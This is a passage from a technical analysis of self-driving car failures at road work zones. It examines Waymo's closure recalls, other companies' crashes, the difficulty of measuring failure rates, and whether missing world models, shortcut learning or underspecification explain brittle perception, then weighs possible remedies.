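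The remedy is more informative than the empty cause field. In June Waymo promised only unspecified software improvements and operational protocols. The July version lists three main software changes, which correspond to different stages:

| Software change | Stage it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Recognition or relation |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Priority |
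| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Action, once the car may already be inside |

Waymo changed both recognition and priority, so its engineers either found problems with both or could not rule one out. They did not change the sensors, and better software could have done little if the sensor data had contained no usable trace of the cones.

Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that enters one. These measures reduce the harm from a missed closure whatever caused it, so they are weak evidence of what the cause was.

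### Why "it could not see the cones" is an incomplete explanation

Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar can measure an upright object such as a cone by day or night, so a car could fail to detect a whole row of cones only if several kinds of sensor missed it at once. On May 18, that would have had to happen in seven cars. This argument against a detection failure is weaker for the Phoenix signs, because only a camera can read them.

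The way the Bay Area cars entered the closed lanes is further evidence. Suppose a car that has not detected the cones makes an ordinary five-second lane change across a row of them. The lane is 12 feet wide, the car is 6.2 feet wide, and the base of each cone is about 1 foot wide. With the same steering pattern as in the earlier cone-row example, some part of the car is over the row for about 1.8 seconds, during which the car travels 175 feet at 65 mph. The gaps between cones in a straight closure at that speed limit are at most about 130 feet, so the car would hit at least one cone.

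At 30 mph the car covers only 81 feet while it straddles the row of cones, and it would hit a cone about 62 percent of the time (81/130). The chance that seven such cars would all avoid hitting a cone is 0.38⁷, or roughly 1 in 900. Closer cones would make that chance smaller.

Waymo wrote that the cars drove "between" the cones, and it did not mention the cars hitting any. If they hit no cones in all seven crossings, they had very probably located the cones as objects to avoid, so relation and priority are the more likely failures. The calculation can't distinguish between those two, and it assumes a cone spacing that Waymo did not publish.

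A passenger's account in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) fits this reading. Elliot Slade says that during a ride along Highway 101 in May, his car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up, while a highway patrol car followed. These actions suggest that the system had detected a reason to leave its lane but then treated the space behind the cones as open road. However, Slade could not see what the system had detected, and ABC7 does not state that his car was one of the seven.

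To determine which part of the system failed, an investigator would need the list of objects detected in the seconds before each entry, the system's calculated boundary of the drivable area, and the scores of the paths it rejected. If the cones are missing from the object list, recognition failed. If they are listed but the drivable area extends past them, relation failed. If the drivable area stops at the cones but the chosen path crosses them, the fault is in priority or in the planner. Waymo has these records for its own cars, but the recall form does not require them.

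### The failures after the update

The June update did not end the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

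The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes this as the second freeway pause since the service began in 2025. Waymo's chronology also includes the restrictions after the Phoenix events, making this the third time in a year that the company limited freeway driving because of closures.

On November 19, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As of November 30, Waymo had not finished a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

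These incidents are good evidence that the June remedy was incomplete, but they don't show which part failed. Waymo may have fixed the priority problem and left some closures unrecognised, or the reverse. The new recall includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not, and Rivers does not say which generation of cars was involved. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" that it does not describe.

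In a related incident without cones on November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it.

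The system would have had to detect the patrol cars as vehicles to steer around them. It evidently did not connect their movement with a closed road, or gave that connection too little weight, so a better cone detector would not have helped.

### Waymo failures that followed a correct detection

Waymo describes the failures in three other recalls as occurring at a later stage of processing. These recalls concern flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and officers directing traffic by hand (the other recall of November 19).

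| Recall | What the car did correctly | What it then did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes | Detected a lane that might be impassable, and slowed | Did not stop |
| School buses | Stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights | Moved off while the lights or stop arm were still active |
| Hand signals | Followed an officer's directions | Moved off after losing sight of the officer |

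The flood case is the clearest failure of action, because Waymo states that the car had detected the hazard. In the school-bus case, the car had recognised the bus and applied the right rule, so the likely fault was in deciding when the rule stopped applying. Waymo also mentioned features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. One of these could have conflicted with the duty to wait for the bus, which would make the case a failure of priority.

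The hand-signal case fits the five stages less well. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, another weak source, describes a crash on May 8, 2026, in which cross-traffic briefly hid the officer who had stopped the car. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Each stage may have correctly processed the sensor data from that moment, and the system may have failed because it didn't retain the officer's signal from a few seconds earlier.

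The school-bus recall also suggests that a fix may not end the violations it targets. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars because most of the known violations happened after the company reported deploying the fix.

### Three crashes involving other companies

#### Xiaomi SU7, March 2025

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and three people died. Xiaomi's highway driver assistance system had been driving at 116 km/h. The car was the standard version, which has cameras and radar but no lidar.

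According to the timeline Xiaomi published a few days later, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car at 22:44:24. One second later, the driver took over, braking and steering. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and its last confirmed speed before the crash was about 97 km/h.

The warning shows that the system had detected something, so this was not a complete failure to sense the roadworks. It came very late. In the two to four seconds between warning and impact, a car at 116 km/h travels 64 to 129 m, or somewhat less if it is braking. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs

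32.2 × 1.5 + 32.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 122 m

to stop. Even at the favourable end of the range, the driver had almost no margin.

The timeline doesn't show when the network first detected the barrier. If it did so one second before the warning, the problem was detection range, and the remedy would be better sensing or recognition. If the barrier had already been in the network's output for five seconds, the system had information it did not use, and the remedy would be an earlier warning.

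Xiaomi also stated that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers and some other obstacles. Because the braking excludes roadworks equipment by design, it cannot be relied on to compensate for a late detection in a construction zone.

#### Apollo Go, August 2025

On August 6, 2025, a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China, with a passenger inside. She was not hurt. Press reports from that week described barriers and warning signs at the site but gave no sensor data or official cause.

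The car could plausibly have failed to sense the pit, for the same reasons as with the trench described earlier. But it is much less likely to have missed any upright barriers around the pit, because Apollo Go's cars carry lidar as well as cameras.

If barriers closed off the whole pit, the car must have hit or displaced one. If they left a gap, the car may have detected every barrier but treated the gap as a way through. That would be a failure to relate the barriers to one another, like the failure the Waymo evidence suggests. If the barriers stood only on another side, nothing upright marked the edge in front of the car. Photographs taken before the recovery crew moved anything could narrow down these possibilities, even without the car's logs.

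#### Tesla in Mountain View, March 2018

The third case is mainly of historical interest because Tesla has since replaced the hardware and software involved. On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot left its lane on US Route 101 in Mountain View, California. It entered the gore, the paved triangle between the through lanes and an exit ramp, and hit the concrete barrier at the end, killing the driver.

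The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, published its report in 2020. Autopilot had been following another car at about 65 mph when it steered left into the gore. With no car ahead, the Tesla sped up from 62 to nearly 71 mph in the three seconds before the crash, towards its set speed of 75 mph. It did not brake or warn the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

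The NTSB attributed the steering to limits in how Autopilot's vision software kept track of the lane. That explanation is consistent with a failure at any of several stages. The network could have missed a worn line, or found the right lines and paired the wrong two, so that the gore looked like a lane.

The system also failed to respond to the barrier, a second failure that a perfect lane detector would have hidden but not fixed. The driver's inattention was a third, and the NTSB also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention. Attributing such a crash to a single stage would leave out two of the three failures needed to cause it.

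### Why field data do not give a failure rate

A failure rate for work zones needs two counts:

failure rate = failures / work zones encountered

News reports and recall forms record some of a system's failures but not how many times it encountered the same situation. Waymo's eleven wrong entries into freeway closures would be a rate of 1.1 percent if its cars had encountered 1,000 closures in that period, and 0.011 percent if they had encountered 100,000. An assessor would probably reject a system with the higher rate and might consider one with the lower rate.

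The same gap makes it impossible to measure the effect of the June update. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, before the update, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, after it. The counts are almost equal, but the amount of freeway driving may not have been, since Waymo restricted it for part of the first period, for instance, and added Austin in September. If its cars met three times as many closures in the autumn, the failure rate per closure fell by roughly 70 percent, but if they met the same number, it fell by only about 15 percent.

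Other denominators, such as total trips, are misleading. Waymo reports more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in 40 days. That works out to one wrong entry per 260,000 trips, but most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane.

Crash statistics don't count failures that end without a collision. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, and Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both could be accurate, but none of the 11 entries ended in a collision, so they would not affect either figure.

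Averages over all driving can also hide poor performance in work zones. If *w* is the share of miles driven in work zones, the overall crash rate is

*R* = *w* × *r*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the rate in work zones and *r*₂ the rate everywhere else. Take human drivers as having a rate of 1 in both places, and suppose that 0.5 percent of miles are in work zones. A system that crashes ten times as often as humans there and half as often elsewhere has an overall rate of 0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.5, or about 0.55. It would appear 45 percent safer than human drivers.

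Tesla's published results have this limitation. *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence Tesla prepared for European regulators, compares Teslas using the driver assistance system FSD (Supervised) with Teslas driven manually with active safety features. It reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with FSD (Supervised), depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for construction zones, weather, traffic density or time of day. The work-zone example above would fall within the 40 to 69 percent range.

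Tesla also acknowledges that drivers choose when to engage the system, which can bias the comparison. A cautious driver may switch it off at the first construction sign. The hardest miles then count as manual driving, which improves the system's record and worsens the manual record it is compared with. Because a human supervises FSD, the collision rate measures the driver and the system together. A driver who steers away from a row of drums prevents a collision that the system might have caused.

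Tesla's engineering tests avoid some of these problems but are much smaller. The company reports no collisions caused by FSD's performance in 793,000 miles across eight European countries. Dividing 3 by the number of miles gives an upper limit of about one collision per 264,000 miles, assuming the miles were independent and represent normal driving. If 0.5 percent of those miles were in work zones, Tesla drove about 4,000 miles there, and the same calculation rules out only rates above one collision per 1,300 miles.

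A company that owns its fleet could count work zones from its own recordings, but it should not use the detector it is assessing to find them. Suppose its cars encounter 1,000 closures and drive into 20 that the detector misses. Searching the recordings for detected work zones would turn up 980 encounters and no failures. The count has to come from an independent source, such as road agencies' records of lane closures, matched to the cars' routes.

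Even a correct total would need to be broken down by type of closure, speed and light, because a car may handle a marked daytime lane shift every time and fail at a row of cones at night. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers would require the same count for humans. The federal count of work-zone deaths is not enough because it leaves out the miles people drove through work zones and the times they entered a closed lane and left it unharmed.

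## Is the missing piece a model of the world?

Several of the Waymo cars had evidently detected something before they failed, and one moved off when it no longer detected the officer who had stopped it. A common explanation for such failures is that self-driving cars match patterns without understanding the scene. On this view, learned perception is brittle because it lacks a dynamic world model, an internal representation of the scene that persists over time and predicts what the sensors should detect next. If this is right, collecting more images of cones is the wrong way for developers to spend money.

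### The argument from bottom-up vision

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) attributes brittleness to a lack of top-down reasoning. Humans combine bottom-up reasoning, which builds a description of the scene from sensor data, with top-down reasoning, which uses expectation and context to interpret that data.

Her main example is a lane line partly covered by snow. A driver sees the snow and the exposed pieces of line and infers where the rest runs. In her account, a vision algorithm fails because the edges it finds no longer match its internal model. She makes the same point with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of notched discs and V shapes in which most people see two overlapping triangles, one with almost no outline.

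The argument has four steps:

1. Learned vision works bottom-up, by matching patterns in sensor data.
2. Uncertain scenes require top-down reasoning.
3. Machine learning cannot supply that reasoning.
4. More training data will therefore not remove the brittleness.

Cummings is more cautious about the last step than this summary suggests. She asks whether filling every gap with new examples is "practical or even possible", and points to the work of collecting data for each new sensor and set of conditions. Her argument is mainly about the effort required, and it leaves open whether enough data would work.

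She also sorts driving tasks into four levels, extending an older scheme by Jens Rasmussen. Uncertainty and the need for top-down reasoning both rise with each level. The last column adds comparable tasks in a work zone.

| Level | What it takes | Cummings's example | In a work zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Practised, automatic control | Keeping between lane lines | Keeping between two rows of cones |
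| Rule | Choosing and following a stored procedure | Stopping at a stop sign | Stopping for a flagger's paddle |
| Knowledge | Using a mental model to form a plan | Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves | Continuing a row of drums across a gap |
| Expertise | Judgement with many unknowns | Several conflicting traffic signs | Old lines, cones and a flagger that disagree |

Cummings expects machine learning to do well at the skill level if the sensors are reliable, and to struggle at higher levels. The levels are useful for planning tests, but a task can move between them. A network trained on thousands of half-hidden stop signs might recognise the next one by pattern matching, without a mental model.

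### Four meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the term for at least four things, and each could supply some of the expectation that Cummings finds missing.

| Meaning | What it contains | What it does about a hidden curb | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked scene state | Positions, speeds and types of detected objects | Keeps the last known position | Loses or confuses the history |
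| Stored map | The road as surveyed earlier | Looks up the position | Out of date |
| Predict-and-check model | Expected sensor readings | Predicts the curb's position and compares it with the measurement | Repeats its own blind spots |
| Learned generative model | Possible future scenes | Generates a plausible curb | Plausible but wrong |

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 kept a running record of the objects around it. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) retell the official timeline in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system's label for her then changed among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. This crash supports the world-model explanation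 better than any of the work-zone failures, because the records show both the repeated detections and the loss of her tracking history.

Jha and colleagues propose a predict-and-check model as the remedy. Many different scenes can produce the same image, so inferring the scene from the image is ambiguous. Their design instead uses the current model of the scene to predict each sensor's reading. A small difference between the predicted and actual readings leads to a small correction, while a large one, which they call surprise, means that a sensor has failed, the software has misread the data or the world has changed.

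A slower second level then uses general knowledge to work out which of these happened. For instance, if a camera detects a bicycle on a freeway that bans them, the bicycle may be a picture painted on the back of a van.

Learned generative models are the newest of the four. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes networks that predict which parts of the space around a car will be occupied over time, and others that generate artificial driving data. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that such models learn correlations, which are not enough for a safety case. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but be unable to show how much a given loss of visibility would increase the risk.

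Only the predict-and-check model fully meets the definition of a dynamic world model given at the start of this section. An assessor who hears that a car "has a world model" should ask which of the four kinds the maker means.

### A hidden curb with and without a prediction

Suppose a car is driving at 30 mph with the curb 3.0 m to the right of its centre. Wet leaves cover the next 7 m of curb and form a sharp border with the asphalt, 2.4 m from the car's centre. The detector measures the edge 20 m ahead, ten times a second.

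A single-frame detector processes each image separately, so it might report the edge at 3.0 m, then at 2.4 m for about five frames, then at 3.0 m again. A planner that keeps a fixed distance from the edge would steer 0.6 m to the left and back. A better single-frame detector could fill in the hidden stretch of curb, because the same image shows the curb before and after the leaves.

A system that predicts and checks begins each frame with an expected position. It divides the prediction error by the error it would normally expect:

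*z* = |*m* − *p*| / √(*s*ₘ² + *s*ₚ²)

Here *m* is the measured position, *p* is the predicted one, and *s*ₘ and *s*ₚ are their typical errors. If both typical errors are 0.1 m, the leaves produce *z* = 0.6 / 0.14, or about 4.2. With a limit of 3, the system rejects the measurement and keeps the curb at 3.0 m. Each rejected frame makes the prediction less certain, so *s*ₚ² grows, in this example by 0.0025 m² per frame. After five frames *z* is still 3.3, above the limit. Then the leaves end, the next measurement matches the prediction, and the car has kept driving straight.

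Now suppose there are no leaves, but a road crew has built a temporary curb 2.4 m from the car's centre. The single-frame detector reports the curb correctly at once, but the numbers are the same as before, so *z* is again 4.2 and the system rejects the measurement. It takes eight more frames for *s*ₚ to grow enough to bring *z* down to 3. By then the car has travelled 11 m and is 9 m, or 0.7 seconds, from the new curb.

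Context can remove this delay. Jha and colleagues suggest that a row of brake lights ahead should lower the model's confidence in its predictions, and a ROAD WORK AHEAD sign could do the same. If the sign raises *s*ₚ to 0.3 m, *z* falls to 1.9 and the system accepts the temporary curb in the first frame. This top-down reasoning is useful, but it depends on the car reading the sign, and it would also make the car accept a border of leaves beside the sign.

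Predictions also cannot reveal what the detector always misses. Jha and colleagues imagine a system that never detects red cars. It also never predicts them, so its predictions seem correct in every frame until the car hits one. A network that never detects drop-offs would likewise register no error on the way into a trench. They propose looking for such faults over a few million simulated miles. Their paper has no experiment, so it does not show that the design reduces failures.

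### Expectation in systems already on the road

The argument's first step, that learned vision works only bottom-up, is too strong. The best lane trackers typically combine several kinds of sensor data with road models that adapt to their surroundings, according to the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety (2023), which sponsored the follow-up to the Duke tests. In the Duke tests themselves, all three cars followed a track without lane markings.

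A personal blog, *Autonomous Systems*, summarises Waymo's December 2025 description of its production system. One network combines the sensor data for quick reactions, a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes such as construction signs, and a third part predicts what other road users will do and checks the planned paths. If the summary is accurate, Waymo was already using prediction and context before its cars entered closed lanes in 2026. These components did not prevent those failures, although they may have prevented others.

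Some crashes happened because the car's software relied on a wrong prediction. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and it rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. A system makes the same mistake if it rejects data showing a temporary curb because it predicted the old one.

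In June 2022, another Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car was going too fast to make that turn, and it hit the Cruise. A better model of how cars move would have ruled out the prediction, so this crash supports the call for world models, although the bus crash is a reason to be careful about trusting them.

Cummings presents the left-turn crash as a failure of judgement under uncertainty and the bus crash as a reason to keep a car's models up to date. Both readings are reasonable, but a car that acts on a wrong prediction isn't working purely bottom-up. The two crashes better fit the claim that these systems make predictions but weigh them badly against measurements.

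Phantom braking, or hard braking for no visible reason, is harder to classify. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), Cummings found both phantom braking and difficulty coping with human driving behaviour in a study of driverless-car crashes in California. A system that checked each new obstacle against the previous frames could ignore one that appeared for only a tenth of a second, but the same check would delay braking for a child who ran out from behind a van.

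### Can training supply the context?

More data did help with work-zone equipment, as the large gains from training on ROADWork showed.

The evidence on snow, Cummings's own example, is mixed. In the simulated German scenes described earlier, training networks on more pictures of the buried line was not enough. Training them to find roadside posts helped a great deal, and this required no explicit reasoning about the road.

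Cummings has since distinguished gaps that data can fill from gaps that it can't. On the podcast The Deep View, she gives the example of a man juggling in a San Francisco intersection. A network could learn to recognise jugglers from perhaps a million images of them in different poses, clothes and light. Rotating emergency lights are harder because they look different from moment to moment, and she says nobody knows how to stop them from confusing computer vision. Her workaround is for the car to pull over until the emergency vehicle has gone, which requires a cautious rule rather than a better model of the world.

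Her later papers also put less weight on the cause of brittleness. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, gives advice that applies whichever explanation is correct: engineers should find out when, where and how a system is brittle, and what extra work this creates for the people supervising it.

In *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (Physics Today, 2026), Cummings criticises neural networks as unpredictable, giving the example of a language model that answers the same question differently each time. Language models vary largely because their software picks words partly at random. Brittleness is a different fault. A trained object detector usually produces the same output for the same image, but a slight change to the image can change that output sharply.

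Other researchers agree that reasoning is missing but think machine learning can supply it. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that reasoning is replacing perception and control as the main obstacle, and proposes using large language models, which are built with machine learning. The University of Leicester presents Alpamayo, an open-source project that includes a driving model from Nvidia, as a step in this direction. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) keeps the learned detector and adds written rules that allow exceptions, such as "drivers typically stop at a red light".

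The path-planning results support the middle position that learned networks can use context, but not reliably enough to steer by it without a check. SAGE's vision-language model identified the closed side of the road correctly in most scenes, but some of its own paths ended there.

People who share Cummings's view often cite how humans learn. Alexandre Alahi, quoted in EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent*, points out that an 18-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already understand the physical world, and that no current AI model could learn to drive in all cities that fast. The comparison shows how useful prior knowledge is, but it leaves out the 18 years the teenager spent acquiring it, so it is not evidence that a model cannot get that knowledge from data.

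*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) notes that brittleness was also a well-known fault of the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied explicit rules written by people. Bottom-up learning therefore cannot be the only cause. The paper attributes the brittleness of both kinds of system to a lack of common sense.

### The detour experiment

A network can also learn a brittle world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a list of symbols for the origin, the destination and then each direction of travel, such as north or east. The networks learned to predict the next direction and never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

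The researchers trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 96 to 99 percent of their complete routes were valid, so by these measures they had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which they call compression. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, so a network with a coherent map would score 1.

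They also tested detours. At each step, with a set probability, software replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | Compression | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
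| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training routes in the first row averaged about 41 symbols. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, about 33 percent of 40-step routes include at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Since 31 percent of routes failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of those routes fail.

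The researchers also reconstructed the street maps implied by the networks' routes. Even the network trained on random wandering produced a map with streets that pointed in impossible directions and needed flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

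These results show that a network can score almost perfectly on single steps and still have an incoherent model of the world. They also weaken the claim that more data cannot help, because the network trained on random wandering coped with detours far better than a network of the same size trained on direct routes. The wandering network also had nearly three times as much training data, so the variety of its routes may not be the only reason. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on artificial games kept making legal moves after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

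Recordings of human driving resemble the direct routes, because people rarely leave their lane and so seldom show how to recover. That is a reason to train on simulated mistakes as well. The experiment is only indirect evidence about learned perception, though, because its networks received symbols instead of images and its detours were wrong turns on an unchanged map, whereas roadworks change the road layout.

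Researchers are still trying to make such learned maps more coherent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-route task again to test networks that learn to predict several steps at once.

### Rare examples, shortcuts and random seeds

Other explanations of brittleness do not depend on a missing world model. The simplest is that training data contains too few work zones, as described earlier.

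Another is shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) consider it the common cause of many failures of deep learning. A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. One skin-cancer network relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The mapping networks that recalled a curb's position from the surrounding buildings took a similar shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note related problems in animals and education, so shortcuts may be common to all learners.

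Giving a network memory can create new shortcuts. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a "copycat" shortcut, in which a network trained on recordings of human drivers learns to repeat the driver's previous action. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the network chooses an action ten times a second. Repeating "stay stopped" is correct 299 times out of 300, and wrong only when the light turns green. A developer who adds past frames to give a network a world model should therefore check that the car still responds to the current frame.

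Another explanation is underspecification, which means that the training data and the test score do not determine which of many possible networks training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. They tested the classifiers on ordinary and strongly altered images.

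| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That is half a point on ordinary images but 11 points on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary images barely predicted which networks would do well on the altered images. In another experiment, the performance of ten networks that examined photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

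A carmaker's retrained network can therefore match the old one on the standard test and still behave differently at roadworks. Bauchwitz and Cummings suspected that software updates introduced hidden faults, and underspecification is one way that could happen. Underspecification cannot explain differences between cars with identical software, because their networks have the same weights.

Underspecification also explains only part of the brittleness in D'Amour and colleagues' results. All 50 networks lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, and the differences between them were comparatively small. The shared loss must have another cause, such as a lack of pixelated images in training.

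Finally, the information may never have reached the software. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* argues that what the sensors physically measure ultimately limits safety and reliability. At 50 m, the trench in the earlier example covers about one row of pixels. A world model could indicate that trenches are likely near roadworks, but it could not locate this one.

### Tests that separate the explanations

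All of these explanations predict poor performance at roadworks, so a low score there cannot show which one is right. To find out, a developer has to change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rare training data | Add labelled examples of the layout that fails | Errors fall for that layout and similar ones |
| Shortcut learning | Keep the road but replace the buildings behind it | The detected edge moves or disappears |
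| Underspecification | Retrain several times with different random seeds | Standard scores match, but roadworks scores vary widely |
| Sensor limits | Show people the same sensor data | People cannot find the edge either |
| No memory of the scene | Show two clips with different beginnings and the same last frame | The output is the same for both |

The memory test could use two simulated clips, one showing a curb 3.0 m from the car and the other a curb 2.4 m away. Both would end with the same image, in which leaves hide the curb completely. A single-frame detector has to produce the same estimate for both, while a system that tracks the scene should produce different ones. Failing this test would show that a system has no useful memory of the curb, but not that this caused any particular crash.

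Testing a learned world model takes more work. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a probe that repeatedly trains a network on small artificial datasets, all consistent with known rules, and examines how it extrapolates. A road version could give the network a few points along a row of cones and check whether it continues the row as a boundary or connects it to the nearest cone across the lane.

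The central question is whether prediction and checking reduce failures more than extra data would. A developer could test this by building three versions of the system: the original detector, the detector with a predict-and-check model, and the detector trained on additional labelled work zones that cost about as much as building that model. The developer would need to train each version with several random seeds and test them all on layouts absent from their training data.

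If the predict-and-check version beat the others by more than the usual variation between seeds, that would be good evidence for the world-model explanation. If the version with more data did equally well, a shortage of rare examples in training would be enough to explain most of the failures. The test should include both hidden curbs and curbs that a crew has moved, because a system that trusts its predictions too much will do well on the first and badly on the second.

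## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A remedy helps only if it acts on the stage that failed. Training on more pictures of cones will do little for a car that detected the cones and still drove between them. Similarly, a better planner cannot avoid a pit that never appeared in the sensor data.

| Remedy | Failures it can address | Result that would show it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted training data | Not recognised, sometimes not related | Fewer misses in cities and layouts left out of training, with no loss on ordinary traffic |
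| Lidar and other sensors | Not sensed | First detection of real curbs, barriers and pits beyond the car's stopping distance |
| Map-change detection | Wrong priority, when an old map outweighs the cones | Most real changes found, with few false alarms per mile |
| Generated training scenes | Not recognised, not related or not acted on | Fewer failures on real recordings of unfamiliar work zones |
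| Work-zone data feeds | Not sensed or recognised in time, wrong priority | Closures already in the feed when the first car arrives |
| Clearer markings and layouts | Not recognised, not related | The same car and software fail less often at the new layout |
| Remote human help | Not related, wrong priority | The car asks before it enters and gets a correct answer in time |
| Keeping the car out | All five | No entries into excluded conditions, checked against independent records |

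### Training on the cases that fail

The ROADWork results make training on targeted data the best-supported remedy for missed equipment. The gain shrank with unfamiliar equipment, and the training could reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic, so a developer has to add local labels for each new region and repeat the tests on ordinary traffic after every retraining.

Targeted data might also help cars read hand signals. In *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of robotaxi incidents and possible remedies, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) cite a network that interpreted traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 percent of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels about 7 m in that time. The test used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, so it gives little indication of how accurate the network would be in rain or when an arm is half hidden. If a flagger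 signaled 100 such cars to stop each day, about three would misread the signal even at 97 percent accuracy.

### Adding lidar for curbs, barriers and pits

Lidar measures height directly, which makes it a good remedy for curbs and barriers that blend into the pavement in a camera image. It is less help with a pit, because a narrow trench can lie between two of the rings that a spinning lidar traces on the road. The gap between neighbouring rings is roughly

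gap = *Z*² × *δ* / *h*

where *Z* is the distance ahead, *δ* the angle between beams in radians and *h* the height of the sensor. With the lidar described earlier, 1.8 m high and with beams 0.4 degrees (0.007 radians) apart, the gap shrinks to 1 m only at a distance of 16 m. Beyond that, a trench 1 m long may not contain a single point.

A car at 30 mph needs about 13 m to stop under hard braking. That leaves 3 m of the 16 m detection range, or a quarter of a second, to detect the trench and apply the brakes. Packing the beams four times as densely only doubles that range, to 32 m, because the required density grows with the square of the range.

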